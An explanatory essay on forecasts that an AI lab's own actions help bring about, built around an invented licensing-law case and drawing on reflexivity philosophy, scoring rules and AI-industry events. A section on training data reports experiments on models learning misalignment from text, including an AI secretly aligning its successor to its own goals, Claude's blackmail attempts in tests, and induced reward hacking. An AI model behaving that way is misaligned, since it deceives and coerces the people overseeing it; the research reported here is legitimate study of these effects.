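# Forecasting outcomes that the forecaster's own organization helps cause

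## How a forecast can change what it predicts

A reflexive forecast is one whose publication or use changes the chance of what it predicts. Machine-learning researchers call this a performative prediction. Forecasts about banks, elections or laws can be reflexive, unlike forecasts of eclipses, because depositors, voters and legislators read them and act on them. Forecasting is harder when the forecaster also helps produce the outcome, as when a central bank predicts its own interest rates or an AI company predicts how society will react to its AI.

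AI companies already make predictions of this kind in private. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026), published by the news site Axios on October 9, reported that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were working through what would follow if an AI disaster turned the public and politicians against them. They expected a large event, most likely a cyberattack, that would cut off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. They assumed that Democrats, strengthened by the November midterm elections, would move fast to shut AI down and then run into obstacles. Congress might lack the expertise, a slowdown in building AI infrastructure could hurt a fragile economy, and anyone can already download open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public. Many insiders told Curi they expected a major event within six to twelve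 months. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company's exercises cover a range of scenarios, which are "not treated as inevitable." Anthropic declined to comment.

The planners were also trying to influence the politics they were predicting. By Curi's account, much of the work was racing to educate members of Congress. Executives thought regulation had no chance of passing then, and they wanted to shape the laws that leaders would seek after a first catastrophe. Curi's account relies heavily on unnamed insiders and gives no probability for any political outcome, so nobody could later score these expectations.

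Suppose a lab is about to release a new model. Its forecasting team has to estimate the chance that, within twelve months of the release, the national legislature will pass a law requiring a license for such models. The team's first estimate is 30%, and nobody outside the team has seen it. The lab chooses the release date and employs lobbyists who talk to legislators. Its investors will study the estimate if it becomes public.

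### Three ties between the lab and its forecast

Publishing the lab's 30% forecast may change the chance that the law passes. A legislator who had thought licensing hopeless may decide that a 30% chance justifies drafting a bill, or a trade association may double its lobbying budget to stop one. A forecaster with no power and nothing to gain can also change the outcome they predict. For example, a university economist who owns no land can publish a wheat forecast that leads farmers to plant something else.

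The lab's conduct can also affect the outcome, separately from the forecast. The lab can release the model before or after an election, test it for longer, or send more lobbyists to the capital. Those choices would change the chance of a licensing law even if nobody read the forecast, including the people who decided on the release. In that case, nobody could react to the forecast or profit from belief in it, so any effect the lab had would come from its conduct.

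The lab also has a stake in what others believe. A low figure may reassure investors, and a high one may persuade wavering legislators to negotiate. A forecaster can have this kind of stake without any influence over the outcome. For example, a company that sells storm shutters profits when householders believe its hurricane forecast, but the forecast doesn't affect whether the hurricane comes ashore.

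These effects need different remedies. Keeping the forecast secret stops outsiders from reacting to it but doesn't stop the lobbying. An independent forecaster would weaken the financial motive, though readers would still respond to the forecast in the same way.

### Forecasts that succeed or fail because people believe them

A forecast is self-fulfilling if believing it or acting on it makes it more likely to come true. The standard example is a bank run. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes an imaginary bank in 1932 that is sound when a rumor spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors line up to withdraw their money, and because the bank cannot turn all its assets into cash at once, the rumor becomes true.

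In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Biggs (2011) describes a bank run that starts when one depositor believes the bank is insolvent and withdraws money. Each withdrawal makes other depositors more likely to believe the same and withdraw too, until the bank fails. The belief is self-fulfilling if the bank would have survived had the depositors believed it was solvent.

Merton worried that the person who spread the rumor would point to the failed bank as proof of having been right, and he called the result a "reign of error." The lab could benefit in the same way if it publishes a high probability for the licensing law, legislators take this as a sign that their colleagues are ready to vote, and the law passes. The lab's record would then look excellent regardless of how likely the law was to pass before the forecast was published.

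Merton required the original belief to be false. That condition fits beliefs about a bank, which has a balance sheet before any rumor starts, much better than beliefs about a law that nobody has drafted. Biggs therefore allows the belief to be "false or arbitrary," where arbitrary means that a different belief would have created a different reality. Biggs also requires that at least some of the people involved misunderstand what happened and think their belief merely reflected the facts. This condition is too strict here, because the lab's figure can change the chance of the law even if legislators know that it encouraged them.

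A self-defeating forecast makes its predicted outcome less likely. Merton mentioned the type in a footnote, as the "suicidal prophecy," but did not discuss it further. The philosopher Harel (2026) starts *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* with an example that Roger Buck discussed in 1963. An agricultural economist predicts a glut of wheat and a sharp fall in its price. Growers believe the forecast, and so many of them put their land to other uses that the glut never comes. The price may even rise a little.

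Some forecasters hope their forecast will change the outcome. OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter in August 2026 that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The signatories urged readers to strengthen their defenses. If hospitals and water plants escape serious harm, an observer won't be able to tell from that alone whether the letter worked or the signatories overestimated the danger.

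### What counts as reflexive

In 1957, Karl Popper wrote of the "Oedipus effect," the influence of a prediction on the predicted event. *The Significance of Self-Fulfilling Science* (Lowe, 2018) describes a lively debate among philosophers of science that followed in the 1960s and died out in the 1970s.

Harel reproduces Buck's four conditions for a reflexive prediction. The prediction's truth must depend on whether it is public or private. That status must be necessary for people to hold the beliefs that lead them to act. They must believe the prediction and act on it, or be ready to if they heard it. Something about the publication or its effects must also be abnormal, or at least unexpected. Grünbaum (1963), in *Comments on Professor Roger Buck's Paper "Reflexive Predictions"*, praised the distinction between normal and abnormal conditions. Under that distinction, however, a lab that routinely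 publishes forecasts to readers who all expect a reaction would seem to fall outside Buck's definition.

In 1973, George Romanos proposed a broader test, under which a prediction is reflexive if the way someone words and spreads it helps make it true or false. Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, takes Romanos to mean that spreading the prediction must be sufficient to change the result, and uses an invented election to show that this excludes predictions that greatly change the odds. Smith leads Jones by nine votes among decided voters, and ten undecided voters will each flip a coin. An analyst expects Jones to win. If the analyst says nothing, Jones wins only if all ten coins favor Jones, a chance of 1 in 1,024. If the analyst makes the prediction on television, 18 people who had not planned to vote turn out for Jones, who then leads by nine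 and loses only if all ten coins favor Smith. The broadcast raises Jones's chance of winning from under 0.1% to over 99.9%, but it fails the sufficiency test because either candidate could win with or without it.

Kopec calls a prediction weakly reflexive if spreading it changes the probability of the predicted event. This definition suits forecasts about a licensing law, because no single announcement determines the outcome.

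Lowe objects that even a definition based on probability misses some cases. In Lowe's hypothetical experiment on whether people will contribute to a shared fund, theory predicts that they will give nothing. Participants who hear the prediction give 20% of their resources, and the others give about 50%. Hearing the prediction brings behavior closer to it but hardly changes the chance of the exact predicted result, zero from everyone. Similarly, a lab's forecast about licensing might help produce a law on safety disclosures that stops short of licensing, and a yes-or-no question about licensing would not capture that effect.

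Harel argues that the definitions given by Romanos and Kopec are too broad. For example, a scientist might predict how many newspaper reports about scientific articles will appear. Editors might then cover the prediction because the scientist is well known, without believing or disbelieving it, and their coverage could bring the total up to the predicted number. Harel excludes this case because nobody acted on a belief in the prediction. That may be the right choice for a philosopher of scientific method, but a lab has reason to use a broader definition. Investors may become alarmed simply because the lab is publishing odds on regulation, whatever they think of the 30% estimate, and their alarm can also influence the legislature.

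Harel also wants a test that scientists can apply. They can only speculate about what would have happened had the forecast stayed private, so Harel compares the same theory's predictions before and after publication. The wheat economist tests a theory privately and finds it accurate. After publication, the growers believe the theory and plant less, and its next prediction fails. If the earlier predictions had also failed, the growers' reaction would be a poor explanation for the later failure.

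One of Harel's real examples shows why that earlier record matters. Decades ago, many scientists expected the snow leopard to die out soon. Governments and other organizations intervened, and in 2017 the International Union for Conservation of Nature took the animal off its list of endangered species. Harel considers this a clear case of a self-defeating prediction, but it is clear only if the early estimates were sound. If they had been too pessimistic from the start, the history would look much the same. The lab has less evidence than the zoologists did. It has one release, one legislature and no earlier cases of the same question, so it has to ask what the chance would have been had it said nothing.

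### A minor problem or a deep one

Kopec writes that by the 1970s, most philosophers who had looked at reflexive predictions thought the trouble they caused was either minor or easy to avoid. Kopec argues against this view with an example in which three voters, A, B and C, choose between candidates X and Y by flipping coins. An analyst hypothesizes that A will vote for X, and so predicts that X will win. The usual measure of how strongly a win for X supports the hypothesis is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the win if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose the analyst stays silent. If A votes for X, X loses only if B and C both vote for Y, so the chance of a win is 3/4. If A votes for Y, X needs both of the other votes, so the chance is 1/4 and the ratio is 3. Kopec then considers cases where the voters hear the prediction and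 react in different ways.

| What the voters do on hearing the prediction | Chance X wins if A votes for X | Chance X wins if A votes for Y | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (the analyst stays silent) | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3 |
| B votes for X outright | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
| A votes first; B and C back X only if A does not | 3/4 | 1 | 3/4 |
| A votes first; B and C join A if A backs X | 1 | 1/4 | 4 |

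In the third row the ratio falls below 1, so a correct prediction is evidence against the hypothesis behind it. An analyst who did not know how the voters had reacted would mistake it for evidence in favor. Similarly, if the licensing law passes, that may support the lab team's picture of the legislature, be weak evidence either way, or undermine it, depending on what legislators did when they saw the figure.

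In *Reflexivity of Predictions as a Statistical Bias*, Cejka (2022) accepts that publishing a forecast can change what an observation proves, but denies that this is a deep difficulty. Cejka treats reflexivity as one more statistical bias, which standard econometric methods can in principle remove. To remove a bias, however, an analyst has to estimate its size, and that usually takes many comparable cases, some with a published forecast and some without. Such cases are hard to find for an event like a country's first law licensing AI models, which happens only once.

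Another way to play the problem down is to argue, as Northcott (2022) does in *Reflexivity and fragility*, that what matters for method is whether a relation is fragile, meaning that nobody can predict when it will hold. Northcott's example of influence without fragility is dog breeding. People's ideas about dogs have changed dogs enormously over perhaps 15,000 years, and breeders can still predict roughly what a given cross will produce. If legislators reacted to published forecasts as reliably as that, the lab could allow for their reaction.

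Harel answers that people's reactions can make an outcome unpredictable, and distinguishes reactions by how foreseeable they are and what the people reacting want. Growers who plant less wheat in response to a forecast are pursuing their own profit in a way an economist could anticipate. A forecaster can sometimes allow for this kind of reaction by finding a fixed point, a figure that is still correct after people have reacted to it. But if an engineer hears that an asteroid will strike the Earth and invents a way to stop it, no forecaster could have included that invention in the prediction. Other people may set out to prove the forecaster wrong. Because they act after seeing the forecast, no published figure can be right if they control the outcome. Harel imagines growers under a price cap who produce too little to discredit the ministry economist who set the price, and concedes that such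 cases are hard to verify because firms would hide them. Legislators who dislike an AI lab would have less reason to hide that they were trying to prove its forecast wrong.

Northcott and Harel both think the seriousness of the problem depends on how well anyone can predict the reaction, so they disagree less than they first appear to. To predict it, the lab would need to know the reaction function, which gives the true chance that the licensing law passes for each figure the lab might publish. Nobody has measured this function for a law like this one, and it would be rash to treat the problem as minor until somebody knows at least roughly what the function looks like.

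### Probabilities and how to score them

Most of this debate concerns predictions that something will or won't happen, which turn out true or false. The lab's 30% is a probability forecast, so neither result proves it wrong. Kopec noticed this gap in the debate, suggested that filling it would require scoring rules, and left that work to others.

Probability forecasts should be calibrated, meaning that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. If the team gives each of 20 bills a 30% chance of passing and six pass, it is well calibrated at that level. If twelve pass, its forecasts were too low. A single forecast isn't enough to tell whether the team is well calibrated.

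The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, can be calculated for a single forecast. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The lab's 30% forecast scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if the licensing law passes and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 if it does not.

Averaged over many forecasts, the Brier score also reflects how well they distinguish events that happen from events that don't, which calibration does not measure. The team that gave 30% to all 20 bills, six of which passed, has an average score of 0.21. Suppose a rival gave 50% to ten of those bills, of which five passed, and 10% to the other ten, of which one passed. The rival is equally well calibrated but has a better average score, 0.17, because its forecasts did more to separate the bills that passed from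 those that failed.

The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that honest reporting earns the best expected score, provided the forecast cannot affect the outcome. Suppose the true chance of the licensing law is 30%. Reporting 30% gives an expected score of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21, where lower is better. Reporting 10% gives 0.3 × 0.81 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.25, and reporting 50% also gives 0.25. Other rules that look just as reasonable lack this property. If the penalty were the gap between forecast and outcome instead of its square, the team would expect a penalty of 0.42 for honestly reporting 30% but only 0.30 for calling the law impossible.

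If the true chance is *q* and the forecaster reports *p*, the expected Brier score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Reporting honestly, with *p* = *q*, makes the first term zero. The second term measures how uncertain the event is, and the usual argument for honest reporting assumes that the forecaster cannot affect it. A forecaster whose published figure moves *q* can change both terms, and can improve the expected score by making the outcome more certain. For example, a forecaster who started the run on the Last National Bank by announcing that it was certain to fail would have earned a perfect score of 0.

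## Tracing the routes from a lab's forecast to the outcome

To judge how much its 30% forecast could affect the chance of a licensing law, the lab's team first has to work out who would react. Investors, rival labs, employers, voters, legislators and the lab's own staff could all act on the figure, and later AI models could learn from text that discusses it. For each, the team needs to know what the reaction would be, whether it would make the law more or less likely, how soon it would come and how good the evidence for it is.

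To predict how legislators will respond to the new model, the team has to make assumptions about how capable it will be, how many jobs it will affect and how dangerous people will think it is. If the lab publishes those assumptions, readers will react to them as well as to the figure. Most of the evidence concerns forecasts about these subjects, because AI companies have said far more in public about progress, jobs and catastrophe than about the odds of particular laws.

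### Investors and rival labs

Forecasts of fast progress can attract the money and competition that produce it. Moore's law is an example. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then at Fairchild Semiconductor, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year. In 1975, by then at Intel, he revised this to every two years. The Computer History Museum's *1965: "Moore's Law" Predicts the Future of Integrated Circuits* calls the prediction a self-fulfilling prophecy because engineers came under pressure to keep up with it. Moore eventually took a similar view. Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* quotes him as saying that the law "almost drove the semiconductor industry."

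*Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, a 2020 history of Moore's law at Fairchild and Intel, explains that Intel could keep to Moore's schedule only if other companies developed the necessary materials and manufacturing equipment in time. Moore and a few close associates therefore promoted the law heavily throughout the industry. They also established national and later international technology roadmaps, which set the direction and pace of everyone's work. A supplier that builds a machine for the next generation of chips loses money if no chipmaker is ready to use it, and that risk is lower when everyone believes the same timetable.

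Moore was in much the same position as the lab, since Intel helped bring about the progress he predicted and profited from it. Nobody knows how much of the progress came from the prediction, because chips were already improving when Moore made it and there is no chip industry unaware of Moore's law to use as a comparison. Belief in the law also had limited power over the pace, since Moore had to lower his predicted rate in 1975. IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* credits the progress to engineers' continuing work and market incentives, and denies that it was inevitable.

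The same worry arose over AI when Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, described how a fictional company called OpenBrain might build superhuman AI within a few years while competing with China. They wrote one ending in which the race continues and another in which the company slows down. They said they were aiming for predictive accuracy and that the scenario was "not a recommendation or exhortation." The AI Futures Project reported in *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* that the website had almost a million visitors within weeks. Members of the team also gave a talk at OpenAI.

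Saffron Huang, who works on the societal impacts of AI, objected that such a forecast helps construct the future it is meant to describe. In Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, Huang compares it to venture capital, where excitement about a technology attracts money that then helps the technology win. Huang also worries that a smooth, detailed story makes the outcome look inevitable, so people who might have changed it give up. A friend of Huang's who works in AI safety found the scenario discouraging. This is only one anecdote, but it suggests that a forecast could come true by discouraging people from preventing the outcome, even if nobody wants it.

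Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, took the objection about money seriously. In the jasmi.news interview *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, he worried that AI companies would use *AI 2027* in their pitches to investors, and would cite China or a less careful competitor as a reason to cut corners on safety. He argued that companies that wanted to go faster would find another justification if *AI 2027* did not exist, and that a public that understood the danger would be more likely to steer away from it. He compared keeping quiet to not telling a bus driver about a cliff for fear that the driver would accelerate.

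It is plausible that companies would have found another justification without *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* noted that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already predicted artificial general intelligence within five years, so investors did not need an outside group to tell them. The same argument is a weaker excuse for a leading lab, because its own forecasts are among the justifications that would remain. It is harder to say whether public awareness slows the race. Huang thought the group should have published policy recommendations with the scenario. In July 2026 Kokotajlo and co-authors called for an international deal that would include a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Nobody has measured how much money *AI 2027* brought into AI or how many people it persuaded to support a slowdown.

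A licensing forecast could lead some investors to press the lab to spend more on lobbying against the law, and others to fund a rush to release models before it takes effect. A rushed release could cause an accident that makes the law more likely. The forecast could also convince trailing rivals that a law could pass, and they may then start supporting one. While at OpenAI, Kokotajlo wrote an unpublished scenario and concluded from it that companies a few months behind the leader would have an interest in calling for regulation. These reactions could come within months, soon enough to affect whether a twelve-month forecast comes true.

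### Employers and workers

In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, forecast that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within a few years. Employers who believe this may stop hiring graduates before AI can do their work, so the forecast could cause job losses even if the technology does not improve as expected.

Some employers appear to be acting on expectations. Fortune (2025) reported that Amazon laid off 14,000 middle managers in October 2025 as it prepared for more advanced AI with a "leaner" workforce. *CFOs admit privately that AI layoffs will be 9x higher this year* (Angelo, 2026) describes a working paper based on a survey of 750 chief financial officers at US firms, 44% of whom planned some AI-related job cuts in 2026. The researchers estimated that this would amount to about 502,000 jobs across the economy, roughly nine times the 55,000 layoffs that employers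 attributed to AI in 2025. They also found that executives perceived larger productivity gains from AI than their firms had achieved. John Graham, one of the researchers, told Angelo that companies had invested and were hoping for results that were not yet showing up in revenue.

Even so, the planned cuts came to only 0.4% of all jobs, and about half of those cuts were in office work. Smaller firms expected to hire more technical staff. The figures on cuts and hiring are plans reported in a survey, and Graham declined to rule out larger losses by 2028.

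None of this shows that Amodei's forecast caused any of the cuts. Amazon develops AI itself and would have had its own expectations. Some of the employers who cut jobs may have seen AI do the work well, and by March 2026, when Angelo wrote, the wider US job market was also weak. Firms also have reasons to name AI when it had little to do with the layoffs. O'Brien (2025), in *Laying off workers because of AI is more of a fashionable excuse*, reported that technology companies announcing layoffs were trying to signal to Wall Street. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calls this practice "AI washing," and Tom's Hardware warned that it may be distorting layoff data. To isolate a forecast's effect, a researcher would need to compare similar employers who differed only in whether they had seen it.

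Workers and students can also react to a forecast. Someone who reads Amodei's may train as an electrician instead of an accountant. That choice would take years to show up in the number of qualified accountants, and neither surveys of finance chiefs nor counts of layoffs would capture it. If enough people made the same choice, employers could face a shortage of junior accountants and have more reason to automate that work.

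A lab's forecast that AI will eliminate jobs and raise productivity may also help cause the job losses while making the productivity gains less likely. Researchers writing in Fortune (2026) analyzed millions of job satisfaction reviews along with companies' financial results, AI investments and layoff announcements. They concluded that layoffs attributed to AI damage employees' attitudes toward the technology, and that those attitudes are among the strongest predictors of whether a firm using AI becomes more productive. A firm that lays off staff because it expects AI to raise productivity may therefore lose the gain it expected.

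This route probably makes the licensing law more likely. If employers cut jobs in anticipation of the lab's new model, workers may blame AI and ask their representatives to restrict it. The political effect would come after the layoffs, perhaps toward the end of the twelve months, and would depend on workers blaming AI, whether or not AI caused the layoffs.

### Voters and legislators

The clearest case of politicians reacting to published odds on AI came in September 2026. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives." Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed that AI could kill all humans. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping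 superintelligence under human control. The figure was Hubinger's personal estimate, not a forecast issued by Anthropic.

Coxon's warning drew 142 million views on X within about 36 hours, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. By the next afternoon, Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, had accused AI companies of a "blind race to build a death machine first," and Representative Ted Lieu had renewed a campaign for an AI kill switch. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who had strongly favored beating China in AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said the technology needed guardrails. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour member of Parliament proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*).

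Published odds were not new, so it is difficult to attribute the reaction to the number. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton had left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI and put the odds of catastrophe at 10% to 20%. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 with a similar warning about safety, his post announcing it drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's post announcing his resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million views in its first two days.

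Lichtenberg points to a change in public opinion to explain the difference. Polls and other tracking showed that a majority of Americans turned against data centers in February and March 2026. By September, 64% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity bills. Coxon's warning therefore reached people who already had reasons to dislike the industry. Shortly before the warning, an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, had also unsettled Washington.

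Lichtenberg also considers what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, then convince others by repeating it. This can happen to true claims as well as false ones, and a small accident, such as which accounts share a post first, can start it. Coxon's enormous audience is therefore little evidence that the warning was more accurate than Leike's or Sharma's. Cascades can also make the reaction function for a forecast differ greatly from one month to the next. A lab's published forecast of 30% odds of a licensing law might have attracted little notice in 2024 but could have become a rallying point in September 2026.

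The response also consisted mostly of statements and renewed proposals. Senator Bernie Sanders organized a briefing on AI's dangers for other senators, but he had already proposed a moratorium on data centers and a ban on superintelligence. In October, the AI executives in Curi's account still thought regulation had no chance of passing at the time. Politicians commented within hours, but a licensing law would need months of drafting, bargaining and votes. Opponents could also organize during those months, so a forecast that at first encouraged supporters might have little effect on the result.

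With *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project published a forecast that only 4% of people would name AI in Gallup's 2027 poll on the most important problem. It reasoned that AI's most frightening capabilities would stay secret, and that few people name even widely shared worries such as climate change, which scored 1%. The scenario's publicity could help falsify this forecast by making more people afraid of AI.

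### The lab's own staff

A forecast can influence the outcome even if no one outside the organization sees it. When a company predicts what its own products will do by a certain date, employees may treat the date as a deadline, as engineers in the chip industry did when they worked to meet Moore's law. Kokotajlo, who used to work at a leading AI company, believes that many employees of such companies expect something like *AI 2027* and are too busy making it happen to write about it. His impression does not establish that any forecast changed their plans, since their plans may equally well have produced the forecast.

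At the invented lab, the 30% estimate for a licensing law would go to the executives and the lobbyists. If the executives ask the lobbyists to get the risk below 10% by spring, the estimate has become a target, and the law becomes less likely if the lobbyists succeed. The compliance staff, expecting a law, might instead start keeping the safety records that a license would require. Once the lab has paid for that work, it has less reason to fight the law and may even want its competitors to bear the same cost.

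These reactions could begin within weeks. Keeping the forecast from outsiders would not prevent them, because the people who choose the release date and direct the lobbying would still know the figure.

### AI models trained on predictions about AI

Developers train language models on internet text, including predictions of how AI will behave. A model might learn from these predictions how an AI is expected to act. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this makes models misaligned, meaning they act against their developers' intentions. The researchers trained four models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems.

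The four models differed only in what their training data said about AI. The researchers trained one on ordinary web text and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI filtered out. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus millions of synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faced a high-stakes choice. The AI chose the misaligned action in one model's documents and the aligned action in the other's.

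The researchers then gave each model 4,174 questions with one aligned and one misaligned answer. Claude Opus 4.5 had written the questions from texts on AI safety. One was based on a scene in *AI 2027* where an AI called Agent-4 works out how to align its successor to itself. The tested model had to choose between building a successor that shared its developers' goals and one that secretly shared the model's own goals. The synthetic documents covered scenarios similar to those in the questions taken from articles, but the researchers wrote none for the questions taken from textbooks.

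| What the model read about AI | Misaligned answers, article questions | Misaligned answers, textbook questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Random guessing would score 50%, so a score of 51% does not show a strong preference for misbehavior. The documents about misaligned AI raised the score by six points on questions that resembled them and had no effect on other questions. The filtered model's lower scores are better evidence that ordinary writing about AI does some harm, although the filter flagged over 9% of the main training text and so removed much more than predictions of misbehavior. Documents about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect.

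Before releasing a model, developers put it through post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. After Tice and colleagues did this and told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on text about aligned AI gave misaligned answers to 9% of the article questions, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on text about misaligned AI also gave fewer misaligned answers than the one trained on ordinary text, the opposite of what a self-fulfilling prophecy would produce.

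In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), OpenAI researchers tried the documents on a larger model, similar in size to the company's o4-mini. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents about aligned AI, another on 230,000 about misaligned AI, and a third on neither. They then trained all three on reasoning, mathematics and code. On multiple-choice questions like those of Tice and colleagues, the copies still ranked in the expected order, though with smaller differences. In more realistic conversations, the two copies trained on the documents behaved about equally well. When the models carried out tasks as agents, the average scores of all three did not differ significantly.

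Other researchers have had more success with documents that explain the principles a developer wants a model to follow. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that such documents substantially reduced misaligned behavior in agents. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) examined how easily later training could undo effects like these, using models of up to 110 billion parameters. The researchers trained a model on documents about dispatchers who assign ships according to a charter of rules, even when a cheaper ship is available. They then trained it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximizing profit led to the same choice. In new cases where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 2% of the examples with ones that favored profit, that figure fell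 to 13%, though the model still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often.

These results make it unlikely that a single published forecast will change how an AI behaves. A forecast of 7,500 words comes to roughly 10,000 tokens, while Tice and colleagues added more than half a million times as much text to change their scores. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* likewise calls anything the group writes "a drop in the ocean." It adds that developers could remove such text from their training data if it proved harmful. In the interview, Kokotajlo argued that if a company's AI would seize power because it had read a scary story, nobody should trust that AI even if the story were removed from its training data.

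A forecast about a named model may be riskier than a story about AI in general. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, preliminary work at Anthropic by Hu, Wright and colleagues, found that training on documents about Claude's tendency to reward hack, or exploit flaws in how a task is graded, could raise or lower that tendency in Claude. According to the AI Futures Project, however, the effect dropped sharply after any post-training that addressed the model's behavior. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reported that Anthropic believes internet text portraying AI as evil was the original source of Claude's blackmail attempts in tests. The company said its post-training at the time had done nothing to correct the behavior.

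This route is also slow. The new model has finished its main training by the time the lab publishes the forecast, so only a later model could learn from it. That model would then have to misbehave in a way that alarmed legislators, all within the twelve months.

### The routes to a licensing law

The lab's direct acts also belong on the team's list. Releasing the model could impress the public, or lead to an accident that frightens it. A low price would spread the model faster and bring any job losses sooner, but it would also give more voters and businesses a reason to oppose restrictions. Lobbyists could defeat a licensing bill or persuade legislators to pass a weaker one. Some of these acts may be reactions to the forecast. If the 30% figure leads the lab to hire more lobbyists, the team should count their effect only once.

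The directions and delays in the table are judgments about the invented case, since nobody has measured them for a real licensing law.

| Route | What could happen | Effect on the chance of the law | Delay | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investors | They pay for lobbying, or for a rush to release before the law | Either way | Months | Chip industry history for forecasts of progress; little for forecasts of laws |
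| Rival labs | They hurry their own releases, or support a law that would slow the leader | Either way | Months | Kokotajlo's reasoning, with no measurements |
| Employers and workers | Employers cut jobs early and workers demand restrictions | Up | Many months | Good evidence of planned cuts; none that a forecast caused them |
| Voters and legislators | Supporters see a chance to act, and opponents organize in response | Up at first, then uncertain | Hours for statements, months for votes | Strong for attention in September 2026; weak for legislation |
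| The lab's staff | Lobbyists try to lower the figure, or compliance staff prepare for the law | Probably down | Weeks | Chip industry history and the impressions of a former lab employee |
| Later AI models | A model imitates predicted misbehavior and alarms the public | Slightly up, if at all | Probably over a year | Controlled experiments, in which later training often removed the effect |
| Release (direct act) | The model proves useful, or causes an accident | Either way | Days to months | No measurements for a licensing law |
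| Pricing (direct act) | More people depend on the model, and more jobs change | Either way | Months | Reasoning only |
| Lobbying (direct act) | Legislators drop the bill or replace it with a weaker one | Usually down | Weeks to months | Curi's report that companies are lobbying; no measure of its effect |

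## Writing the question with the lab's own decisions as conditions

The team's 30% estimate is of little use to executives who are still deciding when to release the model, because it averages over their possible decisions. Suppose the team thinks the licensing law has a 35% chance of passing if the lab releases on schedule and a 15% chance if it waits six months, and puts the chance of an on-schedule release at 75%. The overall chance is then 0.75 × 35% + 0.25 × 15% = 30%. But the estimate would also be 30% if the team gave the law a 25% chance after an on-schedule release and a 45% chance after a delay. Executives who see only the 30% can't tell whether waiting would make the law more or less likely.

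The estimate can also change when nothing has happened in the legislature. If the executives decide to wait, the 30% falls to 15%, and outsiders might mistake the drop for political news.

Outsiders could also use the estimate to work out the lab's plans. Rabinowicz's *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002) gives a formula for the probability of an act, which subtracts the outcome's chance without the act from its overall chance, then divides by how much the act changes the outcome's chance. An investor who knew the team's estimates of 30% overall, 35% if the lab releases on schedule and 15% if it doesn't could calculate (0.30 − 0.15) / (0.35 − 0.15) = 0.75 and learn that the lab will probably release on schedule.

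### One question for each decision

The team can instead ask a separate question about each option the executives are considering:

- If the lab releases the model to the public by March 1, will the legislature pass a law requiring a license for such models by March 1 of next year?
- If the lab holds the model back until September 1, will the legislature pass such a law by March 1 of next year?

The answers are conditional forecasts of the form "if we do X, the chance of Y is p." Both questions end on the same date. The original question covered the twelve months after release, so a delay would have moved the whole period, perhaps past an election. But a delay might only postpone the law past the shared end date, so the team should also ask about a later date, such as two years from now.

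The team also has to decide in advance what happens to the questions if the lab releases in June, which meets neither question's condition. The simplest rule is to cancel any question whose condition isn't met.

The executives may also be choosing between a heavily publicized launch and a quiet one, and between a free product and a paid one. With two possible release dates, that makes eight combinations. The team can keep the list short by including only choices that the executives are making now. The executives will set next autumn's lobbying budget later, so the team can predict it like any other event and account for it in every forecast.

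Conditional forecasts can also help when a warning may lead people to prevent the outcome it predicts. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends giving one figure for the case where people ignore the warning and another for the case where they respond. It suggests that estimates of AI risk differ so much partly because some forecasters silently assume strict regulation or heavy spending on safety and others don't. Stating the conditions would make those assumptions explicit.

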